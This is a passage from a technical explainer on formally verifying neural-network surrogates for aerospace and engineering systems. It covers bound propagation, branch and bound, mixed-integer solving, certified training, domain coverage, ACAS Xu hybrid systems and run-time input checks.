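The lower bound there is 16, so both halves pass. Interval arithmetic can also prove the check by repeated halving, but it needs ten pieces instead of two. Eight of them lie between s = 0.5 and s = 1, where the output is constant but both neurons are rising.

When there are several inputs, the verifier has to choose which one to cut. It can cut the widest side of the box, or multiply each side's width by that input's slope in the linear bound and cut the side with the largest product. Li and colleagues often prefer the rule that includes the slope, although it doesn't always work better.

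Splitting input ranges is impractical when a network has hundreds of inputs. Halving the range of each of the 216 loads in the Airbus networks once would produce about 10⁶⁵ boxes. The verifier can instead split a neuron, treating the inputs that activate it and those that don't as separate cases. PyRAT, one of the tools that Ladner and colleagues describe, splits inputs on smaller problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

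Suppose the verifier splits the second neuron of the example. In the "off" case, s is at most 0.5 and the neuron contributes nothing, so

N ≤ 15.5 + 0.75(s + 1).

If the program still maximizes over the whole cell, it gets 17 at s = 1, which is outside this case. The bound is now worse than before the split. *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that simple neuron splits may fail to tighten linear bounds because the bounds ignore the condition that defines each case. β-CROWN solves this by adding a term β(0.5 − s), with β at least 0. This term is never negative when s ≤ 0.5, so the bound remains valid in the "off" case. With β = 0.75, s cancels again and the bound returns to 16.625.

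That is still 0.025 too high, because the first neuron's upper line was drawn for the whole cell. Verifiers usually compute these intermediate bounds once, at the start, because updating them for every case would take too long. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the condition s ≤ 0.5 to shrink the cell itself, which is quick. The first neuron's input then goes up only to 1, its upper line becomes (2/3)(s + 1), and the bound drops to 16.5. In the "on" case, the cell shrinks to s ≥ 0.5, where the first neuron is always on and the output is exactly 16.5. One split is now enough, whereas β-CROWN without the shrinking would have to split the first neuron too.

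Repeated bounding and splitting is called branch and bound. The property holds if every piece passes, and a counterexample in any piece refutes it. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes the search tree as exponentially large. Fifty neurons that can each be on or off have about 10¹⁵ combinations. Tight bounds keep the search manageable by letting the verifier prove whole branches without splitting them further.

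### Exact solving with on/off variables

Engineers can also give the check to a general-purpose optimiser as a mixed-integer program, which is a problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Let h be a neuron's input, which lies between l and u, and let z be its output. The following constraints, which appear in Ducoffe's 2024 slides as the "big M" encoding, represent the ReLU exactly:

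z ≥ 0

z ≥ h

z ≤ uδ

z ≤ h − l(1 − δ)

δ = 0 or 1.

If δ is 0, the third line makes z equal to 0, and the second then requires the input h to be zero or negative. If δ is 1, the second and fourth lines make z equal to h, and the first requires h to be zero or positive. Neurons that are always on or always off in the cell don't need a δ.

The example has two neurons and therefore four combinations:

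| First neuron | Second neuron | Where this happens | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | s ≤ −0.5 | 15.5 |
| On | Off | s from −0.5 to 0.5 | 15.5 to 16.5 |
| On | On | s ≥ 0.5 | 16.5 |
| Off | On | Nowhere | None |

The largest possible output is exactly 16.5 and the smallest is 15.5, so the check passes. If the upper limit were 16.4, the solver would return an input whose output exceeds it. Exact solving can prove or refute any check on a ReLU network, apart from rounding errors, but it may take far too long.

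To avoid listing every combination, solvers first let each δ take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem much easier. Eliminating δ from the third and fourth constraints then gives z ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l), which is CROWN's upper line. The solver's first upper bound in the example is therefore 16.625, the same as α-CROWN's. Fixing a δ at 0 or 1 is the same as splitting a neuron.

A mixed-integer solver also uses branch and bound, and in practice it differs from a specialised verifier mainly in speed. It solves a linear program for each case, while a specialised verifier can bound thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor. Zhou and colleagues compared their method for tightening bounds with Gurobi, which they limited to ten iterations. Gurobi took 2.47 seconds per round and their method 0.0028 seconds, with similar accuracy.

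### Verifiers in 2025 and 2026

The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines all of these methods. According to Li and colleagues, it usually searches for a counterexample first, then computes linear bounds once, and starts branch and bound only if the check is still undecided. For some smaller networks, it also uses a mixed-integer solver, with bounds from α-CROWN as the l and u of each neuron. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows engineers how to run it from MATLAB.

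In the main track of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems. The organisers also entered a deliberately basic tool, SuperSimple, which searches for a counterexample, computes linear bounds and then stops.

| | α,β-CROWN | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples found | 1,182 | 1,007 |
| Properties proved | 1,982 | 544 |

SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs, partly because it had results on only 17 benchmarks, against the winner's 24. Even so, the table suggests that an engineer can often find a fault in a network within minutes using simple tools, but usually needs branch and bound to prove that a network has none.

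The verifier vibecheck came second, solving 3,108 problems. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Ladner and colleagues list no incorrect answers for vibecheck and one for α,β-CROWN. NeuralSAT, in fourth place, had 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

Tools now verify the ACAS Xu networks much faster than they first did. The original attempts took from seconds to days per property, and some never finished. Zhou and colleagues proved 139 properties in about 150 seconds in total. Their method of shrinking cells reduced the number of subproblems by 64% on these networks. A more thorough version reduced it by 79% but took slightly longer, at 169 seconds. On networks for databases and other computer systems, the thorough version halved the number of subproblems but took almost twice as long as α,β-CROWN without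 it, because each subproblem required more work.

Newer tools also reduce the need to restate a claim as fixed limits. Li and colleagues list squares, products, logarithms and trigonometric functions among the operations that α,β-CROWN can bound. For a reference function with a short formula, an engineer could therefore use the tool to prove directly that 1.05x² − N(x) and N(x) − 0.95x² are positive throughout a cell. A large simulation or table still needs an enclosure first. The competition's new specification language also allows nonlinear operations and properties that involve several networks. Sloping limits can be checked even with a tool that accepts only fixed limits on outputs. In a benchmark that Kaulen and colleagues describe, the designers made the network copy its inputs to its output layer and added another layer that subtracts the sloping line, so the limits on the remainder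 are fixed numbers.

### The Airbus pipeline

Ducoffe and colleagues tested how well these methods work together on the Airbus stress networks, which have 216 inputs, two hidden layers of 165 ReLU neurons, and 81 outputs. They checked the bow tie property, which limits how far any stress may move when every load varies by up to 5%. Airbus had previously assessed the property by sampling random variations around each test point, which was slow and incomplete.

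The new pipeline has three stages:

1. PGD takes 20 steps from the test point, trying to push each of the 81 stresses above its upper limit and then below its lower one. A single violation is enough to refute the point.
2. CROWN computes linear bounds for the points that PGD didn't refute.
3. A mixed-integer solver handles the points that are still undecided. It searches for loads that break at least one of the 162 limits, and if it proves that there are none, the network is stable around that point.

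The researchers ran the pipeline on 1,000 test points and reported detailed results for two networks, one trained for 2 epochs (passes through the training data) and the other for 500.

| | 2 epochs | 500 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Points refuted by PGD | 442 | 448 |
| Points proved by CROWN | 554 | 529 |
| Points proved by exact solving | 4 | 23 |
| Time for all three stages | 16.6 s | 320 s |
| Time without CROWN | 19.8 s | 580 s |
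| Time without PGD | 267 s | 827 s |
| Time for exact solving alone | 267 s | 1,091 s |

The pipeline found a proof or a counterexample for every test point within the 300-second time limit. It was 16 times as fast as exact solving alone on the 2-epoch network and about 3 times as fast on the 500-epoch network. The proofs establish stability around 558 test points for the first network and 552 for the second, but they do not establish accuracy over the domain.

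PGD found every violation, since the exact mixed-integer solver found no others. On the 2-epoch network, PGD also accounts for nearly all the time saved. Without it, the solver must find the 442 counterexamples itself, and the total time goes back up to 267 seconds. Leaving out CROWN adds only about 3 seconds, because the solver computes its own bounds before searching. The researchers expect counterexamples to become harder to find as they make the networks more stable, and say they may then need stronger attacks than PGD.

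The last few points can take most of the time. On the 500-epoch network, the exact solver spent 307 seconds on 23 points, or about 13 seconds each, compared with about 1 second each for the 4 points on the other network. So the longer training made the network harder to verify but not more stable.

### Training a network to pass

A faster verifier doesn't help much if almost half of the test points fail. The failures are concentrated in certain outputs. According to Ducoffe's slides, about 40% of the stresses are problematic and most of the others are naturally stable. Airbus therefore tried to include stability in the training.

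Data augmentation adds varied loads x′ to the training examples and penalizes the network for wrong outputs at x′. Calculating the penalty requires the right output at x′, for which Airbus tried two substitutes: the known stress at the original loads x, and the network's own prediction at x′, moved back inside the bow tie if it fell outside. Both encourage the network's output to change little, even where the real stress changes more. An engineer who wants accuracy could instead run the simulation at x′, which is slower but gives the correct target.

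Certified training computes guaranteed bounds on the network's output during training and adds a penalty when those bounds extend beyond the limits. In the example with two neurons, the linear upper bound of 16.625 exceeds the limit by 0.025. Certified training would adjust the weights to remove that excess, even though the network's real output never goes above 16.5. The finished network should then pass the check with linear bounds alone.

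Airbus tried certified training on five problematic stresses, with a separate network for each. Attacks succeeded 5–10% less often than on the earlier networks, a result Ducoffe calls promising. The gain is modest, and it doesn't show how many points a verifier can prove.

Certified training had a larger effect on a network that estimates how much fuel an engine injects. The network has only 32 hidden neurons because it has to fit on an engine controller. Wong, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Network Virtual Sensors for Fuel Injection Quantities with Provable Performance Specifications*, trained it on readings from two sensors and allowed for errors of up to 1% of the full range in each reading from one sensor and 0.1% in the reading from the other.

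Sensor noise changes the readings but not the amount of fuel, so the correct output y stays the same throughout the box of possible readings. If a verifier proves that the network's output stays between p and q, the relative error is therefore at most

max(|p − y|, |q − y|)/|y|.

Unlike the bow tie, this compares the network with the correct answer, and it doesn't require a Lipschitz constant. Wong and colleagues calculated the worst error for each of 1,000 test points and report the averages:

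| | Ordinary training | Certified training | Certified training for large amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error without noise | 6.61% | 10.78% | 6.53% |
| Error with random noise | 8.76% | 10.89% | 8.21% |
| Worst error found by PGD | 43.88% | 16.40% | 34.26% |
| Worst error from exact solving | 45.63% | 16.51% | 35.55% |
| Quick bound used in training | 50.09% | 16.84% | 38.78% |

Random noise hardly affects the ordinary network, but the worst noise increases its average error to almost 46%. Testing only with random noise would have missed this. Certified training reduces the average error under the worst noise to 16.5%, but raises the error without noise from 6.6% to 10.8%. It also brings the quick bound to within 0.4 percentage points of the exact result, compared with 4.5 points for the ordinary network. Exact solving is therefore almost unnecessary for the network with certified training,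 although it took only 15 to 20 minutes for all 1,000 points.

These figures are averages, so individual points can be much worse. There is also no guarantee for inputs away from the test points. For the ordinary network, the worst-case error averages 125% in the lowest fifth of the fuel range and 15% in the highest. Some of this difference arises because relative error is inflated near zero, so a tolerance floor would make the figures for small amounts easier to interpret.

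Wong and colleagues consider accuracy more important for large amounts, so they also trained a network with the certified penalty applied only to the top 40% of the range. In the highest fifth, this network's average error without noise is 2.8%, close to the ordinary network's 2.5%, and its proven worst-case average is 9.0% instead of 15.1%. Restricting the penalty therefore avoided most of the accuracy loss in that fifth.

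Some checks remain hard even after certified training, at least for large networks. Ladner and colleagues report a test of α,β-CROWN on 60,000 checks of image classifiers that had all undergone certified training. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per check, the verifier left 2,994 undecided. Widening the layers of one classifier increased its share of undecided checks from 6.6% to 14.3%, while its accuracy on ordinary images rose by less than two percentage points.

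## Covering the whole operational domain

The cost of a proof for the whole domain depends mainly on how many cells it needs. For a reference function of one input that is positive and always rising, there is a simple minimum. No output can pass the local check in a cell unless M/m, the highest value of f there divided by the lowest, is at most (1 + ε)/(1 − ε). The highest value in each cell is the lowest in the next, so multiplying the ratios of all n cells gives fmax/fmin, the largest value in the domain divided by the smallest. Therefore

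fmax/fmin ≤ ((1 + ε)/(1 − ε))ⁿ,

and taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln(fmax/fmin) / ln((1 + ε)/(1 − ε)).

For x² from x = 1 to x = 10 with a 5% relative tolerance, the lower bound on the number of cells is 4.605/0.1001, or 46.01, so the proof needs at least 47. The cells widen from about 0.05 at x = 1 to about 0.5 near x = 10. With an absolute tolerance a, f may rise by at most 2a within a cell, so the proof needs at least (fmax − fmin)/(2a) cells. For a = 0.05, that is 99/0.1, or 990 cells.

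Both counts leave the network no room for error. The two limits in each cell meet or nearly meet, so only a function that is constant within each cell and jumps at the borders could pass, and a continuous network can't jump. Even a network that computed x² exactly would need 95 cells for the 5% claim, because its output rises from m to M within a cell and has to stay below 1.05m. The ten-neuron network needs about 180, even with the best possible borders and a verifier that finds the network's exact range. More than half of those cells lie in just a sixth of the domain, between 1 and 1.5 and between 2 and 3, where the error comes closest to 5%.

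If all the cells have the same width, the place that needs the narrowest cells sets the width for the whole domain. For the ten-neuron network, that place is near x = 1.19, where a cell can be at most 1/210 wide, so an even grid needs about 1,890 cells.

### More than one input

Cutting each of d inputs into k parts makes kᵈ cells. The table shows the effect on the two counts of 47 and 180, assuming 2,400 checks per second. Irfan and colleagues reached roughly that speed when they used the verifier ReluVal to find which advisories a collision-avoidance network could give in each of 34.6 million cells. This took about four hours per network.

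| Inputs | Cells at 47 per input | Time | Cells at 180 per input | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,209 | 1 second | 32,400 | 14 seconds |
| 3 | 103,823 | 43 seconds | 5.8 million | 40 minutes |
| 5 | 229 million | 27 hours | 189 billion | 2.5 years |
| 7 | 507 billion | 6.7 years | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 81,000 years |

The checks are independent, so a thousand processors would finish them a thousand times faster. This would help with five inputs but not much with seven.

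The number of cuts per input also depends on f. If f is x₁²·x₂², with both inputs running from 1 to 10, the variation along the two inputs multiplies within a cell, so each input needs about twice as many cuts and the minimum rises from 2,209 cells to about 8,500. An input that has little effect on f needs very few cuts.

Verification time doesn't always grow in proportion to the number of cells, as with Yang and Rinard's tiles. Irfan and colleagues first tried 6.86 million cells, which took about three hours per network and gave no conclusive result. When they used five times as many cells, verification took only a third longer.

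For networks that take a whole function as input, such as a temperature profile, the same problem arises in the space on which that function is defined. *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* (2026) divides a one-dimensional space into a million or more intervals, but in two dimensions its method is limited to a grid size of about 64 to 512. Flat bounds are too loose on such a coarse grid, so the method bounds the function in each cell with a tilted surface fitted to the cell's four corners.

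### Splitting only where necessary

The gap between 180 and 1,890 cells is the reason to split adaptively, starting with large cells and dividing only some of them. Engineers who simulate structures and fluids have long refined their grids this way. *Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks* (2026) uses their term "marking" for the step that selects which boxes to divide. *Certified neural approximations for parabolic obstacle problems* (Damircheli, 2026) marks the smallest set of cells that together account for a chosen fraction of the total error bound. The program halves each marked cell along time and every space dimension, within a fixed limit on the number of cells.

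That rule works for an error summed over the domain, because many cells contribute almost nothing and can stay large. But if the tolerance is on the worst error, one failing cell of any size leaves the claim unproved, so the program has to split every cell that fails.

The splitting program can contain mistakes, and a forgotten cell would invalidate the whole proof without anyone noticing. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for VERAPAK, a verifier that keeps a queue of boxes with unknown status. If a box remains unknown, the program cuts each of several chosen sides into equal parts and puts the pieces back in the queue. A 10 by 8 box with both sides cut into four becomes 16 boxes. The researchers modeled this procedure in the verification language Dafny and proved that the pieces always fill the original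 box without gaps or overlaps.

The model uses exact real numbers, but the program runs in floating-point arithmetic, so Davis and colleagues also test the program on automatically generated cases. Rounding can leave gaps between cells that are absent from the model. For example, a program might divide the range from 0 to 1 into ten cells in double precision, multiplying each cell's index, counted from 0, by 0.1 to get its start and then adding 0.1 to get its end. The sixth cell ends at 0.6 and the seventh starts at 0.6000000000000001. No double-precision number lies between them, so the gap is harmless for double-precision inputs, but the cells no longer cover every real number from 0 to 1. Storing each border once and using it for both neighbours avoids the problem.

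Davis and colleagues also prove that the splitting ends, because a computer can't divide an interval once its ends are neighbouring floating-point numbers. But with their figure of 2⁻¹⁴⁹ for the smallest distance between such numbers, the range from 1 to 10 could be halved 153 times, producing about 10⁴⁶ cells, far too many to check in practice. Engineers therefore choose a stopping size and accept that some cells may still be undecided at that size.

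### The Collins Aerospace method

Clavière, Kirov and Cofer apply adaptive splitting to surrogates in *How to Verify Generalization Capability of a Neural Network with Formal Methods* (2025). Generalization means performing well on inputs outside the training data, and aviation regulators want a bound on how badly it can fail.

1. Divide the input space into regions at various resolutions. The space must be bounded and have few dimensions.
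2. For each region, state the property that the network's error stays below a given threshold at every point.
3. Run an abstract-interpretation solver on every region.
4. Where the solver fails, sample or generate new reference data and divide the region more finely. Heuristics guide the division so that it needs as little new data as possible.
5. Repeat with the new regions.

Abstract interpretation is the general name for methods that compute enclosures, such as interval and linear bounds. These enclosures can be wider than the true range, so a failure at step 3 means only that the region is undecided. The engineer can settle some of these cases by comparing the network with the reference value at each new data point.

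New data also matters when the engineer knows f only through sampled values and a Lipschitz constant. In the running example, the ten-neuron network failed on the cell from 3.95 to 4.05 because its output rises above 16.37, the upper limit derived from the value at x = 4. If the engineer halves the cell without running the software again, the right half runs from 4 to 4.05. Its far end is still 0.05 from x = 4, so the limits for that half don't improve. Running the software once at x = 4.025 changes those limits to about 15.60 and 16.80, and the right half passes.

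Splitting a cell without new data can still help when the bound is loose because of the solver's enclosure of N, which tightens as the cell shrinks. When each run of the software takes hours, it makes sense to try this first and save new runs for cells where most of the looseness comes from uncertainty about f.

Clavière reports using the method to verify a neural network that performs an avionics function. The summary doesn't give the number of inputs, the threshold, the number of regions or the share of the domain the solver verified, so the computation required can't be compared with the counts above.

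### Reporting partial coverage

When the splitting stops, each region is proved, refuted or undecided. An engineer should report the volume of each group separately, because an undecided region may pass with a better solver or smaller cells, whereas a refuted one contains a real violation. A single counterexample refutes a region even if the network is accurate in the rest of it, so the proved volume is a lower bound on how much of the domain is within tolerance. For the nine-neuron network, whose error exceeds the tolerance on 8.2% of the range, the proved share can approach 91.8% as the cells shrink but never exceed it.

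Irfan and colleagues calculated the share of the checked volume in which a network gives the right advisory, for 45 networks that replace a collision-avoidance table for small drones. They grouped neighbouring table points with the same advisory into boxes and used the verifier Marabou to check whether the network gave that advisory throughout each box. If it didn't, they split the box into four and checked each part, until each side was down to 5% of its input's range. The median network gave the right advisory in 99.66% of the checked volume and the worst in 67.03%.

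The true figures for the whole domain could well be lower. The boxes leave out the strips between points with different advisories, where a network is most likely to be wrong. The researchers also checked only about 1% of the boxes. Most took seconds, but checking all of the roughly 3.4 million boxes, at the average of 14 seconds each, would have taken one four-thread job a year and a half.

A coverage percentage is also useful for claims about safety. When Claviere and colleagues couldn't prove that a network-controlled aircraft avoids a collision from a given set of starting positions, they split the set in half and tried again, reaching a coverage of 90.3%. Their map of the unproven starting positions also shows which encounters are hardest to prove safe.

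### Why 99% of the volume isn't 99% of the use

Measuring by volume gives every part of the domain equal weight, but a system in service doesn't encounter every part equally often. Suppose 90% of the inputs to the nine-neuron network are spread evenly between 1 and 2. The network's error exceeds the tolerance for inputs from about 1.06 to 1.80, so about two thirds of all its outputs would be out of tolerance.

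The percentage also depends on how the engineer measures the inputs. If the input were ln x instead of x, the same bad stretch would fill 23% of the range instead of 8.2%. In the simplified horizontal collision-avoidance system that Christensen and colleagues study, the other aircraft can be up to 56,000 feet away. Encounters within 1,000 feet make up less than 2% of that range and about 0.03% of the surrounding area, but 41% of the grid points, because the table's designers placed 13 of its 32 distance values there. Engineers who report coverage should therefore say whether they measured it by distance, area or grid points.

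To estimate coverage by use, the engineer adds up the probabilities that an input will fall in each unproved cell. This requires a model of how people will use the system, and the estimate is only as good as that model. Katz, Julian and Strong (2021) take a similar approach to safety in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*. They use adaptive verification to find which advisories a collision-avoidance network could give in each part of the domain, then derive a probabilistic guarantee for the aircraft from the results. Without a full model, a cruder bound may be enough. If no part of the domain gets more than 20 times the average use per unit volume, an unproved 1% of the volume accounts for at most 20% of the use.

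Averages are especially misleading for collision-avoidance tables. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compares the advisories of five standard ACAS Xu networks with the table's at every grid point the networks cover. The networks agree with the table at 92% to 99% of the points where its advisory is "clear of conflict", but at only 57% to 70% of the points where the aircraft needs to turn.

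An overall percentage can easily hide poor accuracy in the states that need a turn, which are the ones the system exists to handle. If 95% of the states were clear of conflict, a network that matched the table in 98% of those and 59% of the others would still score 96%. States that need a turn are also harder to learn because they form narrow regions with complicated borders.

Not every disagreement is dangerous, since a weak left turn may work almost as well as a strong one. Irfan and colleagues proved that, under fixed speeds and exact turn rates, their networks keep the aircraft at least 1,000 feet apart horizontally when they reach the same altitude. For the original table, they could prove a separation of only 781 feet. But this result doesn't apply to the networks that Boniol and colleagues tested, and engineers can't use the evidence they have collected for a reference to support a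 surrogate that disagrees with it in a third of the critical states.

### Retraining, restricting or falling back

An engineer who can't prove some region has three main options.

The first is to collect more reference values there and retrain. This can work well, as adding one neuron did for the nine-neuron network, but retraining usually changes the network's output everywhere, so the old proofs no longer apply. The verifier has to check every cell again, although the partition and the enclosures of f remain valid. Dividing the job among several networks reduces the rechecking. If one of the 45 ACAS Xu networks changes, the proofs for the other 44 still hold.

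The engineer can also remove the region from the operational domain. The device then needs a check that rejects inputs from that region, and somebody has to decide what happens after a rejection. Removing the region is a good choice for combinations of inputs that can't occur or don't matter, but a bad one for close encounters, where the pilot most needs an answer. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) points out that analyzing how encounters develop can identify states in which no decision affects safety, so that verification can concentrate on the others.

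Finally, the device can keep the original software for the unproved region and use the network everywhere else. If the original is a slow simulation, this may remove the benefit of using a network, because the device has to allow for the longest possible response time, which is the simulation's run time if even one cell is unproved. The approach works better for a lookup table, since the part of the table covering the unproved region takes little memory and is quick to read.

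### Hybrid collision-avoidance systems

Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, built a hybrid of this kind. They cut the input space into boxes along the table's grid lines. A box passes if every advisory the network can give inside it is also the table's advisory at one of the box's corners. For boxes that fail, the device stores the relevant part of the table. In service, a small program first checks whether the current state lies in a stored box, and runs the network only if it doesn't.

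With both aircraft's speeds fixed, there were 304,000 boxes. DeepPoly, a fast method based on linear bounds, processed them in about 15 minutes, and exact solvers then spent two to three days on the boxes it left undecided. Letting both speeds vary would have multiplied the number of boxes by 121, to about 36.8 million, and the exact solvers would have needed most of a year at the same rate. The stored excerpts for the two best networks took only 162 kB and 39 kB, according to Christensen and colleagues.

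The guarantee covers every state inside the boxes, but it does not require exact agreement with the table. In about 13% of the boxes, the table gives different advisories at different corners, and the network may give any of them anywhere in the box.

Christensen and colleagues avoid boxes by rounding the inputs to the table's grid, as in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*. They also store the table's advisory at every grid point where the network is wrong. Their two systems are simplified open-source versions, one for turns and one for climbs and descents.

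| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Inputs per network | 3 | 4 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Points where the network is right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

The finished systems agree with the table at every grid point, by construction. Between grid points, their output depends on rounding, whereas the original versions of these two systems interpolate between the scores. Christensen and colleagues leave a guarantee for continuous regions to future work.

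Christensen and colleagues compare the total sizes of their hybrids, 4.76 MiB for the horizontal system and 222.83 MiB for the vertical one, with the 4 GiB or more that a table-based ACAS X would need. But the hybrids return only an advisory, without scores, and cover a much smaller grid. Both are larger than the simplest exact alternative, a plain table with one byte per grid point, which would take about 2.1 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one. Most of the excess comes from how the program stores exceptions, which take about 280 bytes each in the vertical system. They estimate that a more compact format would reduce the vertical system to about 20 MiB. That is smaller than the one-byte table but larger than a table that packs two advisories into each byte, which would take about 17 MiB.

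Compression matters more for the real system, which would have an estimated 1.2 billion grid points per horizontal subsystem. The hybrid would also grow, since a larger grid has more exceptions to store.

Boniol and colleagues drop the network and compress the table without error. They write each grid point as a string of 30 bits and build a binary decision diagram, which is a chart of yes-or-no questions about the bits in which branches with the same continuation are merged. Neighbouring states usually share an advisory, so many branches merge. Each of the five ACAS Xu tables covers about 90 million states and takes 944 MB, while each diagram takes between 1.8 and 2.8 MB. On a desktop computer, a diagram gives an answer in 0.45 microseconds on average, compared with 1.58 for the networks and 123 for the table.

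The diagrams need no proof of approximation error, because the researchers can compare the generated code with the table at every entry. For a system that only has to name one of five advisories, the diagrams seem to me a better solution than a network with a safety net. But they don't store the scores, which ACAS Xu needs to choose an advisory when there are several intruders, and adding the scores would make them much larger. Stresses, braking distances and power flows are also continuous quantities, so surrogates for them still need cell-by-cell proofs.

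## What a proof over the domain does and does not guarantee

When every cell has passed its check, the engineer has a theorem. Let D be the operational domain, or the part of it that the verifier managed to prove. For every input x in D,

|N(x) − f(x)| ≤ max(a, ε·|f(x)|),

where ε is the relative tolerance and a is the tolerance floor, which may be zero. To rely on this inequality for a device in service, the engineer needs five things to be true:

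1. The cells cover D without gaps.
2. In every cell, f stays within the enclosure that the engineer used to calculate the limits.
3. In every cell, the network's output stays within those limits, as the verifier reported.
4. The device computes the same function N that the verifier analysed, apart from a rounding error that the limits allow for.
5. Every input that the device receives lies in D.

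A wrong enclosure or a wrong answer from the verifier invalidates the guarantee only in its own cell, whereas a device that computes something other than N can violate it anywhere in the domain. Even if all five conditions hold, the inequality only compares two programs. It doesn't show that f describes the world correctly or that the rest of the system can tolerate an error of ε.

### Which inputs belong to the domain

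Engineers usually take the range of each input in the training data and allow every combination of values within those ranges. Liu points out in *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace* that this treats the inputs as independent, although aerospace inputs such as sensor readings are often strongly correlated.

Suppose two temperature sensors on the same pipe each read between 0 and 100 degrees and never differ by more than 10. The possible pairs of readings fill 19% of the box defined by the two ranges. With three such sensors, the figure is 2.8%. A verifier searches the whole box and may return a counterexample in which one sensor reads 0 and another reads 100. The network is probably inaccurate there, because its training data contained no such inputs, but the counterexample is a false alarm. A proof over a box that is too large is still valid, but it is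 harder to get, and the false alarms may lead engineers to retrain a network to fix errors that can't occur.

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a flight envelope, the set of altitudes and speeds at which an aircraft may fly, and draws it as an irregular hexagon. A box around that hexagon has corners that no aeroplane can reach, such as zero speed at cruising altitude.

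Liu, of Collins Aerospace, proposes using the convex hull of the data instead, which is the smallest region without dents that contains every recorded point. For the two temperature sensors, it is roughly the diagonal band where the readings differ by at most 10. The hull has flat sides, so an engineer can specify it with linear conditions on the inputs, which leading verifiers support directly, according to Liu. Liu tested the approach on industrial-scale aerospace networks.

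A convex hull can still include impossible inputs if the relationship between them is curved. At a fixed altitude, the dynamic pressure on an aircraft grows with the square of its airspeed, so at half the top speed it is a quarter of its maximum. The hull also contains the combination of half the top speed with half the maximum pressure. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, reject convex hulls for this reason. They give every recorded point a bell-shaped score that is 1 at the point and falls towards 0 further away, and combine the scores α₁, α₂ and so on into

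α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x))·(1 − α₂(x))·…

An input belongs to the domain if α(x) is above a threshold. The resulting region can have any shape, and verifiers don't accept arbitrary shapes directly, but dividing the input space into boxes would work well. It is easy to calculate the highest score that each recorded point can give anywhere in a box. If combining these scores gives a value below the threshold, the whole box lies outside the domain and the engineer can skip it.

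A domain that is too small is more dangerous, because real inputs then fall outside the proof. Suppose an engineer records 999 flights and takes the smallest and largest value of each input. A new flight has a 0.2% chance of falling outside the recorded range of a given input. With 216 independent inputs, the number of loads in the Airbus stress networks, the chance that at least one is out of range is 35%. Correlation between inputs would reduce this figure, but a convex hull of the same flights lies inside the box formed by these ranges, so it excludes at least as many new flights. Christensen, Köster and colleagues address this problem by setting their threshold with held-out data, so that the share of valid inputs it excludes stays within a documented limit.

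The specification can also be wrong about how people will use the aircraft. In an example from Kaakai and colleagues, a component for takeoff has a specified speed range of Mach 0 to 0.4, but heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during takeoff, so the actual range might be Mach 0 to 0.5. The specified altitudes start at 1,300 feet below sea level, but there is too little data from below sea level to train a network. The network's own domain therefore starts at sea level, and something else has to handle takeoffs from airports below that.

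### Checking inputs in service

Outside D, a network can be wrong by any amount, and its output does not show the error. The ten-neuron network for x² continues in a straight line beyond x = 10, so at x = 20 it returns 290 instead of 400. Below x = 1 it always returns 1, which is four times the correct value at x = 0.5. The device therefore needs a run-time check that each input lies in D before anyone uses the output.

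The input check has to match the domain in the proof. For a box, it only compares each input with its lower and upper bounds. If the proof covers only a convex hull, the device also has to test the linear inequalities that define the hull, because an input can lie inside the box but outside the hull. A broken sensor can easily produce such an input. For example, if one of the two temperature sensors fails and reads 0 while the other reads 80, both readings are within their ranges, but the engineer excluded that pair from the proof as impossible.

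Some bad inputs pass any such check. Kaakai and colleagues describe data that fall inside the domain because of an error, such as the wrong units. An altitude of 3,000 metres that arrives as 3,000 feet is still a plausible altitude. They also describe inputs that seem to lie inside the domain only because its description lacks a parameter. A missing parameter can't make a surrogate differ from its reference, since both take the same inputs, but it can make both wrong. If a braking-distance model has no input for ice, a surrogate within 5% of it will still be within 5% of it on an icy runway, and neither will give a safe estimate.

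### Adding the reference's own error

Let r be the true physical value. If the reference is within 3% of r and the network is within 5% of the reference, the largest possible output is

1.05 × 1.03 × r = 1.0815r,

which is 8.15% too high. The smallest is 0.95 × 0.97 × r = 0.9215r, or 7.85% too low. In general, if the reference has a relative error of at most δ, the total is at most

ε + δ + εδ.

In the worst case, the absolute errors of the reference and the network add up, and a guarantee has to allow for this. The errors can also partly cancel. If the reference is 3% too high and the network is 5% below the reference, the output is only about 2.2% too low.

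Engineers can use the same calculation to choose the tolerance. If the application allows a total error of 10% and the reference may be off by 3%, the network can be up to 1.10/1.03 − 1, or about 6.8%, above the reference and about 7.2% below it. A symmetric tolerance can therefore be at most about 6.8%. One-sided guarantees are simpler to combine. If the reference never underestimates the braking distance and the network's output is never below the reference, the network never underestimates the braking distance either.

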